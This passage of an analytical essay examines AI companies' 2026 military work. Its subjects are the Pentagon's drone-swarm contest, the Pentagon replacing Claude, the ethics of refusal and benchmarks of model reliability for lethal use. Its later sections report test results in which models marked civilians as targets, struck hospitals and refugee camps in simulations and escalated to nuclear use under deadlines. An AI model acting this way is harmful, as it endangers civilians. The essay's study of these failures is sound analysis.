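6. Demonstrated reliability. This is Amodei's condition for fully autonomous weapons. It calls for an error rate that both sides agree on before the trials, and for somebody other than the buyer or the seller to measure it on the version that soldiers will use.
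7. Limits that can be checked. Google's employees opposed all classified work because the company could not see what happened on those networks. A company would meet this test if an outsider with a security clearance could inspect records of the model's use.
8. A set end or exit. Walzer's exception lapses when the danger is no longer imminent. Altman promised to switch OpenAI's tool off if the Pentagon broke the rules, and Amodei offered to help the department change suppliers. The evidence would be a date in the contract after which the company must decide afresh, and a plan for replacing the model.

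### Where the criteria conflict

A narrow role makes it harder for a company to check that its limits are being followed. A model can turn an order such as "send four drones to the ridge" into commands without any information about whether the drones carry cameras or explosives, or who is on the ridge. The company can truthfully say that its model chose no target, but the company can't tell whether the order was for a patrol or an attack on a village. If it supplied the whole system, it could log everything, but it would be much more deeply involved in the killing. The best compromise is probably for the company to keep the narrow role but insist on seeing test results and records for the entire system.

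Defence and human control conflict because defenders often have the least time to decide. When missiles are 90 seconds away, as in Michael's scenario, a person can switch on an automatic defence but may be unable to approve each shot. Directive 3000.09's exemption for some supervised defensive systems seems reasonable when the targets are missiles, because a mistaken shot at a machine usually does less harm than one at a person.

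An emergency also leaves little time for reliability trials. A company's right to leave makes its product less dependable for soldiers, which worried the D.C. Circuit majority. The second conflict is easier to manage, because a company can agree to leave only when a contract period ends and never during a mission.

Since no project is likely to meet all eight criteria, a company has to decide which ones a given weapon must meet. For example, an interceptor that protects a hospital doesn't have to be a last resort, but a drone that finds and attacks people needs human control and proven reliability, however urgent the war is.

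### The drone contest

On January 13, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, announced a $100 million prize contest (DIU, 2026). It ran the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of US Special Operations Command. They wanted an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for a fleet of drones from different makers. Most drones need at least one trained operator each, and commanders can't spare that many people (Defense One, *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, 2026).

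Companies had until January 25 to apply, and those selected had to be able to start testing within 10 days of being notified, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). Five phases, which DIU calls sprints, were to follow over six months. A company that failed one could not go on to the next, and none could join after the first had begun. Michael, who was also DIU's acting director, promised that companies that performed well would "move immediately into follow‑on contracts".

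The first phase covered only software, with tests on real drones to come later. The finished software was to coordinate vehicles in the air and at sea. Manson quotes the Pentagon's description of the later stages, which called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and ultimately "launch to termination". The Decoder takes the last phrase to include attacking the target, but it could also mean a whole flight, from take-off to the end of the mission. For a drone that explodes on its target, both readings include the attack.

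DIU's acting deputy director, Michael Dodd, said in the announcement that the new interface "will directly impact the lethality and effectiveness of these systems". Manson treats this as a sign that the drones were for attack, but defensive weapons such as air-defence missiles are lethal too. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the autonomous warfare group, gave better evidence in the same announcement. He wanted to strike "at a time and place of our choosing, to overwhelm our adversaries", which describes an offensive.

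Donovan also called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. The written guidance was more realistic, allowing for jamming or hills that might cut the link to the operator. The orchestrator had to work with an intermittent connection and might eventually have to run without the cloud. It also had to show operators accurately how much contact they had, "preventing false assumptions of control". Under the guidance, operators could therefore lose control of the drones, but they had to know when this happened.

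An apparently related Pentagon experiment on January 8 suggests what such a swarm could do. According to Breaking Defense, a lead drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. One operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software.

No winner was known by early December 2026. On November 19 the Department of War announced that it had "advanced" the programme and would publish the results when the contest finished, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). By then the contest had run well past its planned six months. The department did not name the companies still competing, so any of those selected in the winter may have dropped out. Meanwhile, the department's plans for drones kept growing. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines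 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that officials were setting deadlines in an internal memo for a new command, which Hegseth had proposed two months before the memo.

### What each company chose

Almost everything known about the companies' roles comes from Bloomberg, which relied mostly on anonymous sources. None of the proposals is public.

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which did not enter a bid of its own. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (February 13, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had selected two defence technology companies with OpenAI as a partner. The submission from one of them, the autonomous vehicle company Applied Intuition, was reviewed by Bloomberg and limited OpenAI to a "mission control" element that would convert spoken and other orders into digital instructions. OpenAI's technology would not operate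 the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets.

An OpenAI spokesperson described an even smaller role, saying that two existing partners had included the company's open-source technology in their bids. Anyone can download and run an open-source model on their own machines, so a partner could have used one without asking OpenAI. But StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge*, a second-hand account of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that OpenAI would help install the model and that the agreements were not final. If that is right, OpenAI chose to take part, though in a minor way.

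Anthropic applied to the contest while it was arguing with the Pentagon over the company's red lines. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, which carried Bloomberg's story, the company proposed that Claude translate a commander's intent and coordinate the fleet. It also wanted a joint research programme on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely. The proposal did not include using AI for autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. These details come from one anonymous person, who also said Anthropic saw no conflict with its red line because a human could monitor the system and stop it.

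Anthropic seems to have thought that a system was not "fully autonomous" if a human could stop it, at least where Claude did not choose the targets. But an operator can't stop the system if their signal is jammed, and the contest required software that would keep working with a poor connection. Anthropic's safeguard would have been weakest in those conditions. The Pentagon did not select the proposal, and Bloomberg could not find out why.

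Google's proposal succeeded, but on February 11 the company told the government it was leaving. Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review, while Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. Google later said it wanted to concentrate on projects "where our models are most effective". Several employees who had worked on the bid were disappointed. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* concludes that the review could not approve a direct weapons application. The review may well have led Google to withdraw, but the records, as Bloomberg describes them, show only that it came before the decision.

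SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI took on the most work. Bloomberg's sources expected them to work together on the entire project, and neither company responded to requests for comment. Elon Musk, who runs both, had signed a 2015 open letter warning about autonomous weapons and had argued for a ban on offensive ones that operate "beyond meaningful human control". That ban would allow a swarm that stayed under such control. Such a swarm is harder to reconcile with another of Musk's earlier positions, which Manson also quotes, against making "new tools for killing people".

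### Whether translating orders is weapons work

A program that only transcribes an officer's words for a person to read and act on, just as it would transcribe a doctor's notes, probably contributes too indirectly to count as weapons work.

The contest required software to interpret orders as well as transcribe them. One of the sample orders in the guidance told the drones to hold position and wait for further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To turn this into machine instructions, the software must decide what counts as a threat and where the line runs. It must also decide what the drones should do if a threat crosses, because the order leaves that out. If the model takes "threat" to mean any vehicle, the drones may react to an ambulance. A radio, by contrast, transmits the officer's own words and leaves the listener to interpret them.

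Heather Roff's question about what "select" means applies here too. If describing a target counts as selecting it, then a model that turns "hit the trucks by the river" into a description for the drones' sensors has done part of the selecting. OpenAI could truthfully say that its model had no authority over targets, even though the model could influence which truck the drones hit.

Small error rates also add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misreads one order in 200 and an officer gives 50 orders in a battle. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

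1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

If the system repeats each order back before acting, and the officer catches nine in ten mistakes, the chance of an uncorrected error falls to about 2.5%. For people near the drones, whether the company insists on this step could matter more than whether its contract describes the task as translation or control.

Translating orders for an armed swarm is therefore weapons work whenever the model's output goes to the drones. Dodd's remark about lethality supports this, because the Pentagon expected the interface to affect how well the drones kill. Taking part does not by itself break a promise to stay out of fully autonomous weapons, because a human can still choose the target and approve the attack. By this standard, OpenAI and Anthropic were both prepared to do weapons work in early 2026, though neither had shown it was a last resort.

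### How the choices score

The table scores the three proposals whose planned roles Bloomberg described. "Not shown" means that no public evidence supports the claim, which is different from evidence against it.

| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better alternative | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Accountable customer | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
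| Defensive purpose | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Narrow role | Met on paper | Partly met | Not met |
| Human control | Not shown | Partly met on paper | Not shown |
| Demonstrated reliability | Not shown | Not shown, but proposed research on it | Not shown |
| Checkable limits | Doubtful | Not shown | Not shown |
| End or exit | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |

Four of the rows are the same for every company because they depend mostly on the contest. DIU justified the contest by the growth of the drone fleet and named no threat that existing systems could not meet. The customer answers to Congress and the courts, but it ran the contest largely in secret, and Special Operations Command declined to comment on it. Every company could leave between phases, as Google did early in the contest, though the promise of follow-on contracts gave the others a reason to stay.

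OpenAI's score for a narrow role is the best-supported favourable score, since it rests on a document as well as on people's accounts. But the same arrangement makes it doubtful that OpenAI could enforce its limits. The company promised that any use of its tools would comply with its usage policy, but a partner running its own copy of an open-source model need not send OpenAI any record of what the model does, and OpenAI cannot take the copy back. Anthropic asked for a broader role and scores lower on that row, but it is the only one of the three known to have proposed research into whether such weapons work safely. The scores for SpaceX and xAI could easily be too harsh, because they may have agreed to safeguards that nobody has described.

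Google has no column because the reports do not describe the role it bid for. Google no longer needed to meet the criteria once it withdrew, but it still signed its classified contract with the Pentagon in April, which covers its Gemini models. A spokesperson distinguished this contract from building custom models for the Pentagon, and The Next Web describes the distinction as one between selling access and building weapons.

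By the eight criteria, the April contract is in some ways worse than a limited role in the contest would have been. It does not define a narrow role for Google, and it leaves Google unable to check that its limits are followed. *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Google must also help change its safety settings when the government asks and has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. The contract does state that nobody should use the models for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". That wording would apparently let the Pentagon use Gemini to help direct a supervised drone swarm, which is close to the work Google gave up in February.

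## Whether a company's refusal changes what is built

When Google left the drone contest in February 2026, the Pentagon continued without it. Supporters of weapons work cite cases like this to argue that a refusal changes only which company gets the contract. In the formula that compares the harms, they are claiming that p, the chance that another builder steps in, is close to 1. But a replacement can also arrive late, make more mistakes or cost more, and p doesn't account for these differences.

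### Glover's weapons scientist

*It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover, opens with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else would take the job if he didn't. Williams used much the same case, George's, to ask about integrity, whereas Glover asked whether the scientist's choice really makes no difference. Glover found the excuse hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, but also alarming, since there is always somebody willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber.

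Sometimes one person's act changes nothing. A candidate who wins an election by 1,000 votes would also have won by 999, because winning is all or nothing. Glover called this an absolute threshold. Some harms, however, come in degrees. If one household leaves its heater on during a power shortage, everyone's blackout may last a hundredth of a second longer. That harm is real even though nobody could notice it.

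To show why such differences count, Glover imagined 100 bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice what any one bandit took, yet all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, and called this the principle of divisibility.

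Whether an army gets a targeting model at all may be a yes-or-no matter, and if three companies offer one that works, the army will still have one after a single refusal. But the refusal can also change the delivery date and the error rate, which vary by degree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the replacement misidentifies 3% of objects where the original misidentified 2%. Over 10,000 objects, that is 100 more mistakes, which the analysts might never connect with the change of supplier. The refusal would then have done harm. If it had instead delayed a system that kills bystanders by six months, it would have done good. Anyone who says that a refusal makes no difference therefore has to show that the replacement will arrive just as soon and work just as well.

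Glover also considered side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can look for more useful research, which his replacement might never have done. His refusal may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he has to keep deceiving his employer, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover thought these effects usually count against taking the job, but not always. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept, whereas a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could influence many people. A frontier AI company is closer to Russell's position. When Anthropic refused, other companies noticed both the refusal and what Anthropic lost by it.

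### How quickly rivals replaced Claude

Before the break, a US official conceded that it would be hard to replace Claude quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). OpenAI signed its agreement on the day Hegseth announced the designation, but its models were not yet ready to replace Claude. In early March, US forces were still using Claude inside the Maven Smart System to help prioritise targets in Iran, according to Washington Post reporting that McNamee summarised for Capital Brief.

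The services and contractors then moved at different speeds. On March 12, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said the company's products were still integrated with Anthropic's and would "probably" work with other models in future, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). Eight days later, a Marine Corps colonel ruled out using Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements.

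On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic, that the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The department missed a target of the end of August, and the BBC reported on October 5 that it had stopped using Claude, according to the Korean report *US Defense Department–Anthropic conflict: Claude removed* (Jeong, 2026). The replacement therefore took a little over seven months. That is slow for a customer at war but quick for the Pentagon. One expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months".

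It is harder to tell how well the replacements work. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS on October 11 that the switch had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. But Michael led the failed negotiations, and Sankar's company sells Maven. Neither gave error rates from before and after the switch. Michael's 90% figure could also refer to users, applications or computing time.

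There seems to be no public figure for what the switch cost. According to Scientific American, engineers had to remove Claude from each system separately, every replacement had to pass security reviews, and staff who had learned how Claude tends to fail had to learn the failures of another model. Knowing these failures matters for safety, because an analyst who knows where a model is weak can check its answers there. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The loss of Claude might not explain much of that difference, because the official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, which a government version of Claude might have lacked too.

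The episode shows that the Pentagon can replace a supplier within a year, but it doesn't show that someone else will build what the supplier refused to. Anthropic had refused two uses and was willing to continue with everything else. Its rivals mostly took over work that Claude was already doing, such as sorting intelligence. None of them is known to have supplied a model for a fully autonomous weapon since then. They may yet do so, but the 90% figure is not evidence that they will.

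### Where the government kept Anthropic

The government was much less willing to give up Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a newspaper story apparently from The New York Times that ChinaTechNews.com reposted in August, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) kept using the model despite the ban. The NSA spies on foreign communications and helps protect military networks. Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and patch holes in the Pentagon's systems. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. A recently departed official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament".

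In June, other agencies were also clamouring for new AI tools, including Mythos, but the White House gave no guidance on whether they could use it, according to *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from all software for weapons and control systems by September 1, or risk their business with the Pentagon. Within a month, officials told them that they could ignore the order for now. The reversal suggests that removal was harder or legally riskier than the Air Force had expected, though it doesn't prove that the contractors had no good substitute.

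Anthropic had not refused to supply the NSA, so Mythos is evidence about how replaceable a model is, not about what a refusal achieves. It suggests that p varies with the task. Several companies could soon summarise intelligence reports about as well as Claude. But for some months nobody could match Mythos at hacking, so a refusal by Anthropic would probably have denied the government a capability it could not buy elsewhere.

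That kind of leverage is shrinking. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", whoever made it. An official quoted in the August story said the department had since integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. According to Sankar, people who build applications for the department now choose among several models. The next company to refuse will therefore face a buyer that can switch models much faster than it could in February 2026.

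### If several companies refused together

One company's refusal achieves little when there are many rivals, even if most of them share its scruples. Suppose that each rival would refuse with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n rivals accepts is

p = 1 − rⁿ

If each rival independently has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one accepts the work is 20% with one rival, 49% with three and 79% with seven. Under a joint refusal, only companies outside the agreement count as rivals in this calculation, because those inside have all promised to refuse.

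It is difficult to keep every company in a joint refusal. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for a company that wants the contract but would prefer that nobody built the weapon.

| | Its rival refuses | Its rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The company refuses | 3 | 0 |
| The company accepts | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the company scores one point more by accepting. The rival reasons the same way, so both accept and score 1, although both would have scored 3 by refusing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic strengthened the incentive to accept, because a company that refuses may now lose far more than one contract.

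The events of February 2026 partly fit this pattern. Altman told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, and a day later OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon. He would deny that OpenAI defected, since he said its contract kept those limits. A company that has no objection to the weapon doesn't face the dilemma. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the military would still have had a supplier if OpenAI and Google had both refused along with Anthropic.

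Secrecy makes joint refusal harder still. Companies that deal with each other for years can sometimes maintain an agreement by punishing anyone who breaks it, but classified contracts make breaches hard to detect. An explicit agreement among competitors to boycott a customer may also break American competition law. Companies would face less legal risk if they published similar red lines separately, but each would be free to drop its own.

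Refusal could have some effect even if not every company refuses. If the three best developers refused and a fourth accepted, the military would get a weaker model, or get the same ability later. It might also agree to limits that it would reject if only one company asked for them. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Michael suggested in September that the free market and talks with industry could deal with any harms from military AI. Refusing to sell is one of the few ways a supplier can use the market to limit those harms, and it works only if the buyer can't easily switch to another supplier.

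On March 13, 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief backing Anthropic's challenge in the D.C. Circuit, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Four technology trade associations filed another supporting brief three days later. But the employees wrote in their personal capacities, and people can object to the government punishing a competitor without wanting their own employer to turn down the work. Google still signed its classified agreement on April 27, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), the same day that its employees' letter against such work became public.

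Glover's idea of a spiral helps explain why these gestures could still matter. When a small party wins more votes than expected, more people think it worth voting for next time, and when it wins fewer, its support can collapse. Refusals may work the same way, with each one leaving the next company that refuses less isolated. Glover warned that nobody can predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow. So far the companies have moved towards signing, which makes Anthropic look more isolated than it did in February.

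### Models that no supplier can withhold

If every company that sells access to its models jointly refused, the military could still use open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so no company can withhold it or switch off a copy the military already has. Sankar named Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron among the models that have replaced Claude. Agencies can run customised versions on their own infrastructure, train them on their own data and keep the resulting weights, according to Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*.

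For any task that an open model does well enough, p is therefore practically 1. Closed developers who refuse can withhold only what their models do better. If open models trailed the best closed ones by six months and every closed developer refused, the military would get a given ability roughly six months later, plus the time to adapt and test the open version. Six months could decide a contest between hackers, but would matter less for a weapon that takes five years to build.

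Turning a model's weights into a weapon still requires someone to adapt the model, connect it to sensors and test it. A company that refuses to lend its engineers slows this work, but the delay may be short because other contractors sell such help.

A company that publishes a model's weights also gives up some of its ability to refuse weapons work later, as OpenAI's place in the drone contest showed. If it wants to keep that ability, it has to consider this before it releases the weights.

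### If a rival state builds the weapon anyway

Altman's remark that "China is rushing ahead" applies the same premise to countries. If OpenAI refuses and xAI does the work, the Pentagon gets xAI's system instead of OpenAI's. But a Chinese drone swarm would not replace an American one, so an American refusal could leave the United States facing that swarm without its own. China's progress therefore affects how much harm would follow if the United States went without the weapon.

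The two versions of the premise don't fit together well. A threat from China, like any emergency, gives a company a strong reason to take part only if few others could replace it, and in that case its refusal would make a real difference.

A state also has more to lose than a company from refusing alone. Glover gave the example of a country in a nuclear standoff that disarms because the world would be better if everyone did. If it is the only one to disarm, its enemies may destroy it. But this risk doesn't show that a rival would build weapons regardless of what others did. A Chinese programme may be partly a response to the American one, and an agreement could change both.

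China has shown signs of interest in arms control for AI. Some Chinese officials had been talking privately about forms of it, according to an August newspaper story. Evan Medeiros, a Georgetown professor who once worked on the National Security Council, said that the Chinese refuse to engage on nuclear arms control but "appear more interested in the case of AI". The story also reported that American experts put China about six months or less behind the United States in the most advanced models.

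According to the same newspaper story, Trump planned to discuss AI with President Xi Jinping again in Washington in late September 2026, and the two were due to meet twice more before the end of the year. Trump had not explained what he wanted from such talks.

An agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI would commit the American government to a limit much like Anthropic's red line, over which the Pentagon dropped Claude. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer switches on a drone and watches it find and attack targets. Compliance would also be hard to check, because the same drone can either wait for approval or attack without it, depending on a software setting that satellites can't see. An American company can't yet cite China's restraint as a reason to refuse, but it also can't assume that China will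 reject limits, since some Chinese officials are already discussing them in private.

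## Whether current models are reliable enough for lethal use

Amodei refused to let Claude power fully autonomous weapons because he thought frontier models weren't reliable enough. The Pentagon also wants reliable weapons, so tests could settle part of the disagreement. If another supplier usually steps in when one refuses, the safety of people near the weapons depends on how reliable the supplied models are.

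### What a weapon has to get right

A drone that patrols a road looking for rocket launchers, for example, has to tell a launcher from a lorry loaded with pipes. When dust hides half the vehicle, it should hold fire or ask its operator instead of guessing. Its mistakes should be predictable enough that the operator knows where not to send it. It shouldn't attack a plywood decoy or miss a real launcher that the enemy has hidden under a tarpaulin. It has to do all this even in places and weather that its testers never tried.

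A single accuracy score can hide a failure in any of these. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, describes a framework that rates agents separately on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Even for identification alone, a single score can be badly misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose the drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are lawful targets. The software flags 90% of the targets and 2% of the other objects, which comes to 9 targets and about 20 objects that are not targets. Although it classifies about 98% of the objects correctly, more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

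The result depends heavily on how common targets are. The table keeps the same software and changes only the number of targets.

| Lawful targets among 1,000 objects | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| 500 | 450 | 10 | 98% |

If testers used pictures in which half the objects were targets, they would conclude that the flags are almost always right. On the road with 10 targets, the share of non-targets wrongly flagged would have to fall from 2% to 0.1% for nine in ten flags to be correct.

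A person or a second program can check the flags. An officer who rejected four in five of the wrong flags and kept all the correct ones would leave 9 targets and about 4 mistakes. A second program with the same error rates as the first would leave fewer than one mistake on average, but would miss about one more target. That result requires the two programs' errors to be independent, which they would not be if both used the same outdated map.

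### Identifying targets

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026) describes tests in which models were asked to locate people and targets in drone and satellite images. According to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026), the models usually complied and often marked civilians, though the tests did not assess real-world targeting accuracy.

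Models trained for one kind of image can score very well on it. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez (2026) adapted a model that handles both images and text to a public collection of radar images of military vehicles, and it identified detailed features of the vehicles with 98% accuracy. But a test on military vehicles doesn't show how often the model would mistake a bus for one, which is the figure that matters most when targets are rare. A later paper, apparently from the same team, *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026), reports that the early radar work had problems with overfitting (learning the peculiarities of the training images) and invented output.

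### Knowing the laws of war and following them

Leading models answer questions about the written rules accurately. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military documents about the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 shared the best score, 95.4%. One question is about what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions. Answering it doesn't require the harder judgment of whether 15 deaths would be excessive in a particular attack.

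GPT-4o did much worse when it had to choose military actions in simulations. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on a civilian hospital, a refugee camp and a religious gathering. Llama struck at least one civilian target in 67% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 17%. The list named these targets, so the models had not misidentified them.

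The figures are lower per decision. GPT-4o averaged 1.5 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, in which six countries with three actions a turn can take 252 actions, so about one action in 170 was such a strike. Drinkall also warns that half the actions available to the models were attacks, which may have encouraged aggression. Still, a military officer who ordered strikes on civilian targets at that rate would be dismissed.

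*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested newer models on 136 written scenarios based on wars since 1945, with the names removed. Each of nine models drafted a plan, and three AI judges scored it using checklists that military lawyers helped design. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the laws of war in 92% of the cases where those laws constrained the plan, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. Their violations were mostly subtle, such as misjudging whether the harm to civilians was proportionate. Claude's score rose to 94.5% when it reasoned at length before answering.

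The remaining violations are hard to interpret. The scenarios concentrate on dilemmas such as human shields, so an 8% failure rate doesn't mean that Claude would break the law in 8% of ordinary attacks. The three models that judged the plans matched human experts in 85% to 93% of cases on the 27 scenarios that both assessed, so the judges' errors were about as frequent as the violations they found in Claude's plans. All three judges were also among the nine models tested.

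The smallest models did far worse, complying in only 31% to 38.5% of cases. Compressing them to save memory reduced compliance to between 7.5% and 14.5%. These results matter for drones because a drone that loses its link to a data centre needs a model small enough to carry. However, these were general-purpose models, and a manufacturer could train a small model specifically for the weapon.

### Conflicting information and changing behaviour

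Military commanders receive false reports, some of them planted by the enemy. Li and colleagues replaced parts of their scenarios with contradictory reports from apparently credible sources. When 40% of the information was contradictory, the quality of Claude's tactical decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 40% of the information lowered the score only to 0.74. The models tended to choose one report and ignore the others rather than become more cautious. Human staff officers would also do worse with contradictory reports, but the study doesn't measure by how much.

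Operators also need to know what a model will do when it is given the same situation twice. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied which country had to decide. They gave each version to eight models five times each, shuffling the order of the possible answers, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers matched for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Nearly all the nuclear recommendations were threats rather than strikes.

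Requiring five matching answers is a demanding test, because a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would pass only about 44% of the time. The researchers also used a setting that lets answers vary, and a military customer could choose one that allows less variation. But consistency alone would not make a model reliable enough for lethal use. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

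Pressure can change a model's behaviour more drastically. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used even tactical (smaller, battlefield) nuclear weapons, and it lost every game against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. Testers who had seen only the games without a deadline would have predicted restraint. The sample is small, and the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

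Older war games produced similarly worrying results. Payne summarises two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models escalated simple conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts. Those models are long out of date, and war games about national leaders are only indirect evidence of how a model would operate a drone over a road. But they do show how poorly a model's behaviour in one setting can predict its behaviour in another.

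### AI targeting in Iran and the strike on Minab

The Washington Post reported that US forces used Claude to help prioritise targets in Iran. The report doesn't establish what part AI played in any particular attack, including the one on a school in the southern town of Minab.

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on February 28, the first day of the war, and reportedly killed more than 120 children. In September the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) attributes the strike to the United States and examines whether it broke the laws of war.

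Most of what is known about the cause comes from leaks. Bloomberg interviewed officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, and a partisan newsletter relayed the review's findings (Erfan 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). The review reportedly concluded that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. The newsletter's headline overstates that finding, which doesn't single out AI.

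*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the basic problem to an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (PressTV, 2026) reports a more serious allegation that senior commanders bypassed warnings in a database that information about Iranian targets was out of date. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster, and its report apparently relays CNN.

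If the record was wrong, a model could have processed it correctly and still recommended the school as a target. A human analyst could have made the same mistake, although one with enough time might have looked for a newer photograph. A finding of "overreliance" would describe how people used the software, so it wouldn't show that a model malfunctioned. In March, Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer thought the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. That may be right, but it is an opinion about semi-autonomous weapons in general, not evidence about what happened in Minab.

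Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, has since tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software that compared every target record with a recent satellite image might have identified the school. Minab is therefore a poor argument against all AI in targeting, though it is a much better reason not to let a faster system replace the people who would have checked its data.

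### Comparison with soldiers and specialised systems

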